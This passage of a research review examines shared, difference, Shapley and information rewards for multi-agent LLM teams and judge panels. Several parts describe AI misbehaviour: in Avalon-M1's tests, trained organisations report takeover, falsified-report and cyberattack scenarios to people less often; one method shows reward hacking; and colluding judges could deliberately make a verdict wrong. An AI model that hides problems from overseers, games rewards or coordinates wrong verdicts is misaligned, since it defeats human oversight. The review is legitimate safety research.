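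Mixing three model families helped more than changing the form of discussion, raising the maximum effective size from about 1.8 to 2.9 on the mathematics problems and from 1.2 to 1.9 on hard exam questions. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that small and frontier models shared few errors. Their mixed panel had the most effective votes, but the weaker members' mistakes kept it from being the most accurate.

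### What can a reward change if members err alike?

The panel's vote was wrong on 280 of Kohli's 1,000 questions. On 51 of these, no judge had the right answer, so no reward for speaking up, holding firm or deferring wisely could have corrected the verdict. On the other 229, at least one judge was right, and a reward might in principle teach the rest to recognize when to follow that judge, though this would be difficult. Kohli tried established methods of giving better judges more weight, and even with the correct answers available, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The classifier from He and colleagues suggests that the way models argue contains further clues, but nobody has shown that a shared reward teaches panel members to use them.

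Shared errors also weaken the reward itself. Consider three judges who are each right 92% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56 like the three frontier models above. One judge's vote decides the verdict only when the other two disagree, which happens with probability

2 × 0.92 × 0.08 × (1 − 0.56) = 6.5%.

Under a shared verdict reward, a judge's own vote affects its reward on about one question in 15, so the reward provides little training signal. If the judges' errors were independent, the vote would affect the reward 14.7% of the time.

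A reward can correct an error that every member makes only if it changes what the members find out, not just how they respond to one another. It could encourage them to run a program, consult a source or check a step they now skip. But training reinforces only what the models sometimes do already, so if no member ever reaches the right answer to a certain kind of question, training has no right answer to reward.

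Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make judges' errors more alike. Hossain and colleagues trained three small open models separately and used each with two prompts, which made six judges. Training hardly changed their average error correlation, which went from 0.174 to 0.153, or their accuracy, which went from 61.3% to 62.0%. Because accuracy changed so little, the result is weak evidence about heavier training. The models also did not share a reward. Choosing judges from model families that fail on different questions is a more reliable way to make their errors more independent.

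## What happens to language models trained on one shared reward?

Training several language models on one shared reward has had mixed results. In one system with two members, one gradually stopped contributing. In a larger system, members checked one another's work more often as training went on. Nearly all the evidence comes from systems that answer questions, solve problems or build software, so it bears on judging only indirectly.

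### One score for every word

A shared reward affects a model through a number called the *advantage*, which measures how much better an attempt went than usual. In the simplest version, described in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward across the attempts. The training algorithm applies that number to every token the model wrote during the attempt, making those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

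The same method works for teams. In *s³* (2026), eight independent teams attempt each problem, and every token that any member of a team writes receives the advantage

(the team's reward − the average of the eight rewards) / the standard deviation of the eight rewards.

A team member that finds the decisive error gets the same advantage as a teammate that only writes "I agree", so the method relies on comparisons between teams to tell them apart. Behaviour that is more common in successful teams becomes more likely, while behaviour that is equally common in successful and unsuccessful teams gets no net reinforcement. But if a member is idle in every attempt, the comparison provides no evidence against idleness.

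Teammates can also hide a member's effect on the result. Suppose three judges assess the same solution four times, and the majority is right three times. The average reward is 0.75, so each judge's advantage (without dividing by the standard deviation) is +0.25 when the majority verdict is right and −0.75 when it is wrong.

| Attempt | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Verdict | Advantage for all three |
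|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | right | +0.25 |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right | +0.25 |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | −0.75 |
| 4 | right | right | right | right | +0.25 |

Judge C's two wrong votes receive a total of +0.5, and its two right votes receive a total of −0.5. Training therefore makes judge C more likely to vote wrongly, because the other two judges happened to be right when it was wrong. Rewarding judge C for its own accuracy would have made it more likely to vote correctly.

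Bad luck like this is fairly rare in a small panel. The next table shows how often a group of four attempts pushes a judge in each direction, assuming that each judge is right on 70% of its attempts, independently of the other judges.

| Reward | Judges | Towards the right answer | Towards the wrong answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-accuracy reward | any number | 75.2% | 0% | 24.8% |
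| Shared verdict reward | 3 | 44.8% | 6.8% | 48.4% |
| Shared verdict reward | 11 | 15.7% | 6.9% | 77.4% |

Helpful groups outnumber misleading ones by more than six to one with three judges, but by only about two to one with eleven, when most groups give the judge no training signal. The average training update still moves the judge in the right direction, so the errors would cancel out over enough attempts, but a larger panel needs many more attempts.

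*COSAC* (2026) gives an example in which four language models voted in turn on the answer to a question, each seeing the earlier models' reasoning and answers. Two were right and two were wrong, but all four received the same shared advantage of −0.016. A method that estimated each model's contribution gave the right ones +0.040 and +0.138 and the wrong ones −0.109 each. This is a single attempt chosen to illustrate the method, but it shows that a shared advantage doesn't separate right votes from wrong ones when a panel is divided.

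Training can also become unstable when team members do different jobs and the algorithm compares all their rewards with one average. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a remedy that compares each member's reward with that member's past rewards.

### The member that stopped contributing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, an existing system in which two members solve mathematics problems by taking turns. One plans and monitors progress, and the other does the reasoning. Both are the same model with different instructions. The only reward is for the final answer, and training applies it equally to every turn.

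The researchers measured how much each message influenced the next one. They prevented the model from attending to a message and checked how much this changed the probabilities it assigned to the words in the next one. A small change meant the message had little influence.

Before training, both members had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning member's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The reasoning member often summarized or copied what the planner had written, or left its turn blank.

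In one case, the problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner noticed that L appears twice but missed the second E, and calculated 2,520. The reasoning member wrote nothing until the planner declared the problem finished, then gave 2,520 as the answer. After a revised training method that Zhang and colleagues call Dr. MAMR, the planner instead asked which letters were repeated. The reasoning member found both pairs and reached the right answer, 1,260.

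The table shows the system's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Version of the system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0% |
| After ReMA's shared-reward training | 74.4% |
| After the same training, with instructions against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| After training with Dr. MAMR | 78.4% |

The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% amounts to three problems, too few to show that the training did harm. Across seven mathematics tests, ReMA's shared reward raised the team's average accuracy slightly, from 50.2% to 52.0%, but a single model trained without a partner reached 55.1%. Dr. MAMR reached 58.4%.

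ReMA's training was also unstable. Its average reward collapsed to zero after about 150 training steps, and a smaller model collapsed after only 20.

The influence measure is better at detecting idleness than good work. A blank message can't have contributed much, but a persuasive mistake may influence the next message as strongly as a correct argument.

### Was the shared reward to blame?

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of the training algorithm. ReMA divides the training signal from each attempt by its number of turns, so that long conversations don't dominate. If one attempt succeeds in two turns and another in six, with the same advantage, each turn of the shorter attempt gets three times the weight. They prove that a turn in the shorter attempt produces a larger update unless the turn in the longer one contributes enough to make up for the division.

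Attempts with blank or copied messages had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps, so training reinforced them more strongly when they succeeded. Dividing by the number of turns works a little like the length penalties discussed earlier, although nobody intended it to discourage work.

This explanation is incomplete, because the division strengthens punishments as well as rewards. The paper claims that short attempts are penalized less when they fail, but its own inequality implies that they are penalized more. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, the two effects cancel on average. The division favours short attempts overall only if they succeed more often than long ones.

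Dr. MAMR removes the division, rewards messages that influence later ones, and trains the reasoning member to discard its earlier work when starting over would help. Zhang and colleagues tested the method without each change. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the full method scored 52.3%. Accuracy fell to 47.9% with the division restored, 45.3% without the influence reward and 50.6% without restarts, so removing the division helped, but so did the other two changes.

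The shared reward probably let the laziness persist, even if it didn't start it. A blank turn receives the same advantage as the planner's work, so when a team succeeds despite an idle member, training reinforces the idleness. Dr. MAMR keeps the reward for the final answer and adds information about individual messages. More detailed rewards don't always help, though. When the researchers used a separate model to score every turn, training collapsed after 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing better work.

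### A team that learned to review its work

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that a shared reward can work without individual credit. It trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run small organisations. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists, who share files and communicate on a message board. Training adds up everything the organisation earns, turns the total into one advantage, and applies it to every token written by every member.

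Training covered 147 environments, including software development, finance and scientific research, and the time limit rose from two hours to just over five. Most of the reward was shared, but there were also penalties for faulty tool calls and for hiring fewer specialists than allowed. Because of the hiring penalty, the size of the organisations is not evidence that the model discovered the value of teamwork, and the specialists' behaviour once hired is more informative.

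Average scores on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, an organisation of up to eight specialists beat a single copy of the same model on 12 of the 16, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. On a set of difficult olympiad proofs, the organisation scored 39.0% and the single copy 23.8%. Organisations did not generally help with programming, and on one test of work in a computer terminal, the organisation scored 41.6%, below the single copy's 48.3%.

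Much of the advantage came from doing more computation. Where the organisation beat the single copy, making the single copy write as many tokens as the organisation did recovered about four fifths of the gain. When eight copies worked alone and another copy chose the best answer, the result came within a percentage point of the organisation's average. The organisation's clearest advantage was speed. The researchers estimated that it was about three times as fast as the longer single run and nearly twice as fast as the eight independent copies.

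The members also checked one another more. Zarov and colleagues counted a message as a peer review if it evaluated another member's work and gave a verdict. The share of organisations with at least one such review rose from 40% to 67% during training. Specialists hired as verifiers, reviewers, critics or auditors rose from 13% to 26% of all hires. Longer time limits leave more room for a review, but the amount of review text per hour also rose, from about 900 tokens to 2,900. The researchers found a similar increase on tasks outside the training set.

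Training also changed the division of labour. In software projects, the organisations increasingly put one lead engineer at the centre and had other members test and review the code. The lead made twice as many tool calls to produce work as the other specialists did. That count leaves out testing and review, through which some of the others were finding the lead's mistakes. Zarov and colleagues did not establish how much the reviews improved the results, so some of the checking may have been useless.

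### Why did this team keep working?

The tasks may partly explain the difference from ReMA. Many of them award partial credit, so each member can raise the score independently. In one run, an organisation was writing a chess program, and its lead engineer reported that 1,150 of 1,270 tests were passing. Of the remaining failures, 72 involved an unusual form of castling and 40 involved finding checkmate, and each group had its own specialist. Since the time limit made it hard for one member to do everything, the organisation lost points when specialists were idle.

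The scale of training may be another. Each step used 200 to 900 groups of 16 attempts, or roughly 3,000 to 14,000 in total, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 128 attempts per step. More attempts make it easier to separate a member's effect from its teammates' luck. Even so, Zarov and colleagues doubt that their method alone would be enough for hundreds of members.

No experiment separates these explanations. The researchers also lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so they can't attribute the improvement during training to the shared reward in particular. *Avalon-M1* does show that peer review can become more common without any reward for individual contributions.

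### Fewer reports to people outside the team

Zarov and colleagues tested whether the trained organisations would do something harmful and whether they would report a problem to people outside. They ran three simulated scenarios 30 times at each of ten points in training. In one, the members could take control from a human committee. In another, they faced pressure to sign a falsified safety report. In the third, other agents urged them to join a cyberattack.

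| Scenario | Harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from people | No member did it | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Falsified safety report | At least 99% refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, then 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | No member joined | 77% of runs | 0–3% from step 150 |

Members kept refusing throughout. Reporting fell and stayed low in the first and third scenarios, while in the second it fell and then largely recovered. The members usually still recognized the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, until step 180, at least one member considered alerting the people in charge in 97% or more of the runs, even though almost none did so by then.

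Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments do not isolate the cause. They did not compare the results with a similarly trained single agent, so the decline might have happened without a shared reward. Still, a reward that depends only on a panel's verdict also gives a judge no reason to warn the developer about something the verdict doesn't cover, such as a leaked answer key.

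The shared reward did not make the members more trusting either. In the stag hunt game, eight players each choose between a small guaranteed payoff and a larger one that requires at least six of them to cooperate. The share choosing to cooperate fell from 98% to 56% during training. In their reasoning, the members cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but did not become more openly selfish. Learning to work together in one setting evidently did not carry over to all others.

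### Training models to discuss

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, trained models for the kind of discussion described in the previous section, using a reward that is only partly shared. A separate model scores each answer by estimating the probability that it is correct. Each member's reward combines the score of its current answer with the average score of all members' later answers.

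Suppose two members answer twice, and later scores count as much as current ones. If a member's first answer scores 0.4 and the two second answers score 0.8 and 0.6, the reward for that first answer is

(0.4 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.55.

Even a wrong first answer can thus earn a reward if it improves other members' later answers. In the last round there are no later answers to improve, so each member's reward is only its own score. The reward never depends on the majority vote.

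Trained models made better use of discussion. Park and colleagues trained small models to decide whether one statement follows from another, then tested groups of three on school mathematics. The groups' accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.0% over three rounds, while that of untrained groups fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. In a related test, training hardly changed how well a model answered alone, so the models seem to have learned to handle discussion rather than the subject. When the researchers instead trained a model to copy successful discussions, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points in both the second and the third round.

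Park and colleagues also tried extra incentives for deferring well. One rewarded a member for switching to the majority's answer when that answer was right, and penalized the member for abandoning it. This widened the gap between good and bad switches by 9.5%, from 17.6 percentage points to 19.2. The improvement came entirely from bad switches falling from 5.3% to 2.7% of cases, as good switches also became slightly less common.

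The other incentive rewarded leaving a wrong majority for the right answer and penalized the reverse. The paper reports an improvement of 2.57%, but the rates it prints imply none, since the difference is 6.8 percentage points with or without the incentive. The incentive for following a correct majority did better even on this measure, at 7.4 points. These differences are small, so they offer little evidence that the models learned when to disagree with a majority.

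Unlike an agreement reward, neither incentive rewards members for joining a wrong majority, so both need a grader that can identify correct answers. The main experiments compare trained models with untrained ones, so they don't show how much of the improvement depends on sharing the reward.

### Changing who reads whom

*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the debating models unchanged and trains two small controllers to manage the debate. After each round, one controller chooses which answers each model will read next. The other adjusts how varied each model's next answer is likely to be. Both learn from a single reward for a correct final answer.

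During a debate, the controllers receive measurements of how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are, but not the correct answers. They learn which patterns of reading tend to lead to correct answers. The table shows results with Qwen3-8B, an open model, averaged over four tests of each type.

| Method | Mathematics | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without discussion | 65.2% | 68.2% |
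| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Debate with trained controllers | 72.3% | 73.7% |

The controlled debates also used less than a third as many tokens as ordinary ones. Performance fell when the researchers replaced the first controller with a fixed rule, either that every model read every answer or that no model read any. The controller therefore does more than reduce discussion.

A shared reward is easier to learn from here because there are only two learners, each with a limited set of choices. Because the training never changes the debating models, the experiment does not show that such a reward would make them less deferential. It also does not compare the shared reward with individual rewards. But it suggests a practical alternative for a panel of judges: use the verdict reward to decide what each judge sees, and leave the judges unchanged.

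### How close are these tasks to judging?

The voters in *COSAC* and the debaters in *MAPoRL* and *Group Perspective Matters* work much like a panel of judges. They give answers that others may read, and in most cases a vote combines those answers. However, they answer questions instead of assessing someone else's answer. The peer reviewers in *Avalon-M1* do assess other members' work, but their reward depends on the finished product, not on whether their reviews were right. ReMA is the least like a panel of judges, because its members divide one solution between them and never vote.

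Developers usually train judges one at a time. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method gives a judge a reward of 1 if its final verdict matches the correct label and 0 otherwise. This rewards the judge for its own accuracy. None of the teams described here provides a comparison in which several judges learn from the same labels under a shared reward.

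Judging may also be harder to train with a shared reward. A mathematics team whose members are all idle almost never finds the right answer, so it is almost never rewarded. But three judges who choose between two answers at random still reach the right verdict half the time, and training then reinforces whatever they wrote.

A collective verdict also earns no partial credit, so a judge's correct vote adds to the reward only if it changes the verdict. In the chess project, by contrast, each specialist could make more tests pass regardless of what the others achieved.

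## Can each member be paid for the difference it makes?

A shared verdict reward treats the judge that found an error and the judge that missed it equally. A marginal-contribution reward instead gives each member the difference between the verdict's score and the score it would have had if that member had acted differently. In a 2026 experiment on a checking task, this was the only reward tested that made a group's claims more reliable than they were before training.

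### The verdict with and without a judge

The basic version is the *difference reward*, which Wolpert and Tumer described in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001). If *G*(*z*) is the verdict's score when the members produce outputs *z*, then member *i* earns

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z* with member *i*'s output replaced by a default).

The default can be silence, a fixed answer or a random one. In the three-judge example, suppose a right verdict scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the default is a coin flip. When the other two judges agree, replacing the third judge's vote with the coin flip can't change the verdict, so the third judge earns 0. When they split, the coin would produce a right verdict half the time. A right vote then earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a wrong vote earns 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

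The other judges split on 42% of questions, so an honest judge's reward averages 0.42 × (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.084. This equals what a judge gained by checking under the shared reward, because a judge that doesn't check guesses at random.

Under the difference reward, a right vote averages 0.21 and a wrong vote −0.21, a difference of 0.42. Under the shared reward the averages are 0.91 and 0.49, and the difference is also 0.42. The two match because the difference reward subtracts an amount that the judge's own vote can't affect. A judge with reason to skip a check or vote against its evidence under the shared reward therefore has the same reason under the difference reward. In a panel of eleven, checking still gains the judge only 0.021.

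The difference reward improves the training signal. In the earlier example of four attempts, judge C learned to vote wrongly because its teammates happened to be right whenever it was wrong. With the difference reward, judge C earns 0 on all four attempts and learns nothing, while judges A and B both learn to vote correctly. The table repeats the earlier calculation of how often a group of four attempts pushes a judge in each direction.

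| Reward | Judges | Towards the right answer | Towards the wrong answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared verdict reward | 3 | 44.8% | 6.8% | 48.4% |
| Difference reward | 3 | 88.7% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Shared verdict reward | 11 | 15.7% | 6.9% | 77.4% |
| Difference reward | 11 | 35.2% | 0% | 64.8% |

Part of the improvement comes from comparing each attempt with a coin flip rather than the average of the four attempts. Rewarding the judge for its own accuracy relative to a coin flip would push the judge in the right direction every time.

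### Choosing the default

Suppose the default is a vote for "safe" instead of a coin flip, and the other two judges split. If the work is unsafe, the default gives a wrong verdict, so voting "unsafe" earns 1 and voting "safe" earns 0. If the work is safe, the default is right, so voting "safe" earns 0 and voting "unsafe" earns −1. A correct "safe" vote never earns anything, but the right vote is still worth 1 more than the wrong one in both cases, so the incentive hasn't changed.

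Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, took the member's own usual behaviour as the default. Their method trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the team's expected reward *Q* for any combination of actions. Member *i*'s advantage is

*A*ᵢ = *Q*(all actions) − the average of *Q* over the actions that member *i* might have taken,

where the average weights each action by its current probability and keeps the other members' actions fixed. A judge that is right 70% of the time and finds the others split earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for a right vote and −0.7 for a wrong one. These average zero for every judge, good or bad. The *counterfactual baseline* is therefore useful for training, but a developer can't use the average to decide which judges to keep.

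Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) proved the general rule behind these examples in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. Subtracting from a member's reward any quantity that doesn't depend on that member's own output leaves its average training update unchanged. The subtraction can therefore help only by reducing noise, and a poor estimate of the quantity can add more noise than it removes.

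Their experiments show both outcomes. Several copies of a small Llama model each answered a mathematics problem, a router picked one answer, and the grader scored only that one. To calculate each member's contribution, the researchers had to estimate the scores of the ungraded answers. Their first estimate divided by the router's probability of picking each answer, which became tiny for some answers once the router had learned to favour certain members. With this estimate, the updates were 1.9 times as noisy as under the shared reward early in training, and 15.4 times as noisy after training. With the exact contributions, they would have been 0.37 times as noisy.

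A revised estimate reduced the noise to 0.73 times that of the shared reward, but teams of three did not learn better with it. Accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with the revised estimate, 3.4 with the original and 4.6 with the shared reward, differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

With nine members, the shared reward was much noisier, and rewarding members for their own contributions began to help. Ben-Gal and Tong gave different rewards to identical copies in the same team, so the copies had the same teammates and the same luck. At the three main learning rates, the copy that learned from its estimated contribution beat the copy with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of those rates, 4 of the 10 copies with the shared reward ended up more than five points worse than before training, while none of the other copies did.

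The nine-member test was a favourable setting, because the router picked answers at random and the members never read one another's work. In that test, rewarding only the member whose answer the router picked did nearly as well. A panel that votes on questions with an answer key is an easier case than these teams, because a developer can compute each member's contribution exactly from the recorded votes.

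### The dissenter whom the others outvote

If one judge is right and the other two are wrong, a difference reward gives the right judge nothing, because replacing its vote with a coin flip wouldn't change the verdict. Each of the wrong judges loses 0.5, so training discourages their mistake but doesn't reinforce the correct vote. In a panel of eleven, every judge gets zero unless the vote splits six to five, which doesn't happen on most questions.

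The *Shapley value*, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, credits a member for the difference it makes at each point where it could join the group, not only when it joins last. In a panel of three, the verdict could start as the majority of three coin flips, with the judges replacing the flips one at a time in random order. Each judge's credit is the change in the expected score when it joins, averaged over all orders. If the lone correct judge joins first, the chance of a right verdict rises from 50% to 75%. If it joins second, after one wrong judge, the chance rises from 25% to 50%. If it joins last, the chance stays at 0% because the two wrong judges already form a majority. Its average credit is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.17.

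For a panel of *N* members, where *v*(*S*) is the score that a subset *S* achieves, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

summed over every subset *S* that leaves out member *i*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. The credits always add up to the whole panel's score minus the score with nobody present.

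Other rewards favour dissenters more strongly. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) studied a theoretical model of people who predict an outcome together and imitate those who earn more. In this model, market-like rewards led to herding and left the group with less information. Mann and Helbing proposed rewarding accurate minority predictions instead, which gave the group the best possible diversity and accuracy in the model.

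Wang, Su, Long Wang and Plotkin (2025) proposed a related reward in *Individual incentives that promote collective intelligence*. Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, restate it as

member's reward = member's opinion × (truth − verdict),

where the truth and the verdict are each +1 or −1. When the verdict is right, the bracket is zero and nobody earns anything. When it is wrong, the reward is positive for reformers, whose opinions would have moved the group towards the truth, and negative for everyone who supported the mistake.

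The table applies all four rewards to the three judges. The reformer reward is halved to put it on the same scale as the others, and the minority reward gives 1 to a judge that is right when the majority is wrong.

| Case | Judge | Difference reward | Shapley value | Minority reward | Reformer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Each judge | 0 | +0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Two right, one wrong | Each right judge | +0.5 | +0.33 | 0 | 0 |
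| | The wrong judge | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| One right, two wrong | The right judge | 0 | +0.17 | +1 | +1 |
| | Each wrong judge | −0.5 | −0.33 | 0 | −1 |
| All wrong | Each judge | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | −1 |

Under the minority reward, the panel earns something only when its verdict is wrong, so judges that can coordinate have an incentive to make it wrong. Three such judges might pool their evidence, then have one vote for the likelier answer and the other two vote against it. A judge would then earn 1 on 78.4% of questions instead of 18.9%, but the verdict would be wrong on 78.4% instead of 21.6%. The reformer reward removes this incentive because the panel's total is never above zero and reaches zero only when the verdict is right.

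Wang and colleagues simulated about 10,000 voters who each saw one factor relevant to the outcome and copied the strategies of better-rewarded members of their group. Voters rewarded for their own accuracy all end up watching the single most informative factor. The reformer reward made a single large vote almost perfectly accurate when the factors' effects added up. It failed when the factors interacted and the voters were divided into groups whose majority verdicts went to a second vote, because it rewarded voters whose group had not affected the result. Limiting the reward to voters in closely divided groups solved this, and accuracy reached 92–97% on four test problems.

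Their definition of "pivotal" includes a voter on the losing side of a close vote, so a lone correct judge on a panel of three would still earn its reward. But a panel of panels would need the same restriction at every level, and adding levels makes rewards rarer and learning slower. The voters are also far simpler than language models. Each follows one factor and learns by imitation, so these results support the logic of the reward but don't show that it would train AI judges well.

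### An audit with different kinds of pay

In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) give the most direct comparison of rewards on a checking task. They took the documentation of 16 software projects and planted 20 contradictions in each test collection, each made by rewriting one passage to conflict with another. Groups of language models searched the passages and reported pairs as contradictory, quoting the conflicting text. Each group's answer was the combined list of its members' reports.

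Three scores measure the result. *Recall* is the share of planted contradictions that the group found, and *precision* is the share of its reported pairs that were real. *F1* combines the two. If a group reports *r* pairs, *h* of them real, and *t* contradictions were planted, F1 is 2*h* / (*r* + *t*).

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in groups of four for 40 steps. They rewarded one version for its own F1, another for the group's F1, and a third with *Shapley credit* based on the group's F1. They then tested the models in groups of four and eight on collections not used in training.

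| Training | Recall, four members | Precision, four | F1, four | Recall, eight members | Precision, eight | F1, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5% | 13.0% | 33.9% | 19.5% |
| Own success | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| Team reward | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 13.7% | 16.0% | 15.8% |
| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.1% |

For a group of four, these percentages work out to roughly 1.2 real contradictions and 2.5 false ones per collection before training. With the team reward, the group found 1.7 real contradictions but reported about 9 false ones. With Shapley credit, it found 1.8 real ones and reported 1.3 false ones.

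The model trained on its own success more than doubled its F1 when working alone, yet its groups did worse than untrained ones. This is probably because each group combined its members' findings into one list. Several members can find the same real contradiction, but their false ones are more likely to differ, so they accumulate. When judges vote, wrong votes partly cancel out. The result is therefore a warning about rewarding checkers for their own accuracy when they pool their findings, but is much weaker evidence about such rewards for judges that vote.

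### When is a doubtful claim worth reporting?

He and colleagues worked out how confident a member must be before one more claim raises the expected score:

- If the score is recall, any claim with a chance of being right is worth making, since a false one costs nothing.
- If the score is F1, the chance must exceed half the current F1.
- If a real finding adds 1 point and a false one subtracts *c* points, the chance must exceed *c* / (1 + *c*).

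The untrained group of four had an F1 of 10.5%, so adding a claim with just over a 5% chance of being right would be expected to raise F1. A reward for F1 can therefore encourage many weak claims even when training works as intended. With four members, the team reward raised F1 slightly, from 10.5% to 10.9%, while precision fell by more than half. With eight members, both precision and F1 fell.

These thresholds don't explain why Shapley credit did better, because the same F1 threshold applies to it. The more likely reason is which members are penalized for false claims. In an example from He and colleagues, there are four contradictions to find and *c* = 0.25. Member 1 reported two real contradictions. Member 2 reported one of those two and one false one, and member 3 reported three false ones. The group therefore found two contradictions and made four false claims, for a score of (2 − 4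 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.25. The last column adds the difference reward for comparison, with silence as the default.

| Member | Own success | Team reward | Shapley credit | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: two real | +0.500 | +0.250 | +0.375 | +0.250 |
| 2: one real (a duplicate), one false | +0.188 | +0.250 | +0.063 | −0.063 |
| 3: three false | −0.188 | +0.250 | −0.188 | −0.188 |

The team reward gives member 3 as much as the members who found something. Shapley credit splits the duplicated finding between the two members who reported it and penalizes the author of each false claim. The difference reward gives those two members nothing for the duplicate, because the group would still have had the finding if only one of them had reported it. This reward encourages members to look in different places, but it could also discourage them from confirming one another's findings.

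In training, He and colleagues multiplied each member's Shapley share by the number of members and mixed it with a quarter of the team reward. With four members and a score like the one in the illustration, a false claim that only one member made would lower its author's reward by 3.25 times as much as under the team reward, and each teammate's by only a quarter as much. They also passed half of any positive share to any members whose messages the finding had cited. In a separate test where each member could open only part of the documentation, the shares worked about as well without this step.

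Dividing credit carefully doesn't fix a bad score. When the researchers credited a group for any reported pair containing an altered passage, even if it named the wrong partner, the number of claims per run rose from 2.1 to 17.7 and precision fell from 33% to 12%, although the credit was still divided by Shapley shares. Penalizing false claims heavily (*c* = 0.5) had the opposite effect. The groups became more precise, but they reported fewer than two claims per run and lost some real findings along with the false ones.

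This small experiment trained one model with four billion parameters and tested each version on 16 collections with two random seeds. Even the best group of four found fewer than one contradiction in ten, and with eight members Shapley credit raised F1 by only 0.6 points over no training. Precision under Shapley credit also fell from 25% to 20% in the first ten training steps recorded, so the effect was not steady, and 40 steps are too few to show where it would settle. The most convincing result is the large gap in precision between Shapley credit and the team reward, because it appeared at both group sizes.

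### Why did a team reward work elsewhere?

In *Avalon-M1*, organisations trained with one shared reward learned to review their work, whereas the team reward in the audit led to many false claims. One likely reason is that the audit used far fewer attempts. It used 8 group attempts at each of 8 questions per step, or 2,560 over all 40 steps, while *Avalon-M1* used at least 3,000 in a single step. With that many attempts, the effects of teammates' luck are more likely to cancel out.

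Carelessness also has different consequences in the tasks. If one member of a software team writes faulty code, tests fail, other members notice and somebody has to fix it before the work can continue. In the audit, a false claim went straight into the final list, and nobody had the job of removing it. The score then fell only slightly, because a group that finds few contradictions already has a low F1.

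The model in *Avalon-M1* was also 30 times larger, and may have started out better at recognizing doubtful claims. No experiment has varied these factors separately. *Avalon-M1* also didn't test individual credit, so its team reward may have worked, but more slowly than a reward for contributions would have. In ReMA, one member stopped contributing, which shows that a small team can also have the opposite problem of saying too little.

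The comparison suggests that a plain verdict reward is riskiest for a panel of judges when training is short, the panel is large, and nothing filters out a member's mistakes before they reach the verdict.

### Paying for information

A judge may contribute more by what it tells the others than by its vote. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, developed a way to measure this contribution. Their models had to choose the option with the highest total from a table of ratings of −1, 0 or +1. Each model saw only part of the table, so the team had to exchange ratings.

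Because the table is so simple, a program can calculate exactly how likely each option is to be the best, given what a model has seen and heard. The *surprisal* of the correct option is −log₂ of that probability, so it is 2 bits at a probability of 1/4 and 1 bit at 1/2. The value of a message is the total reduction in surprisal across the models that receive it:

value = surprisal before the message − surprisal after it.

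Suppose a model reports that option A has a safety rating of +1, and this raises the probability that each of two listeners assigns to the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2. The message is worth 2 bits, or nothing if the listeners already knew the rating. A useful question also earns a reward, based on what a truthful answer would be worth.

A model could be rewarded for inventing a rating that happened to point its teammates towards the right option, so the method gives a statement a positive reward only if it is true and the speaker had evidence for it. It also adds a penalty for fabrications. True statements can mislead temporarily, for instance when teammates hear the best option's one poor rating before its good ones, so the method doesn't penalize a model for sharing them. Each model also privately states its choice and calculates the totals, and earns a reward for using what it has been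 told.

This solves the outvoted dissenter's problem, because a judge earns its reward by giving the others useful evidence, whatever they do with it. It also rewards asking questions, which a reward based on the verdict encourages only indirectly.

Chen and colleagues trained three small models this way and tested them on seven other collaborative tasks written in ordinary language. All three improved on every task and had higher total scores than models trained in the same environment but rewarded only for the team's final result. The trained models disclosed more of their private evidence and were less likely to ignore what teammates told them. One of the seven tests, BenchForm, comes from research on models that abandon correct answers to join a wrong majority.

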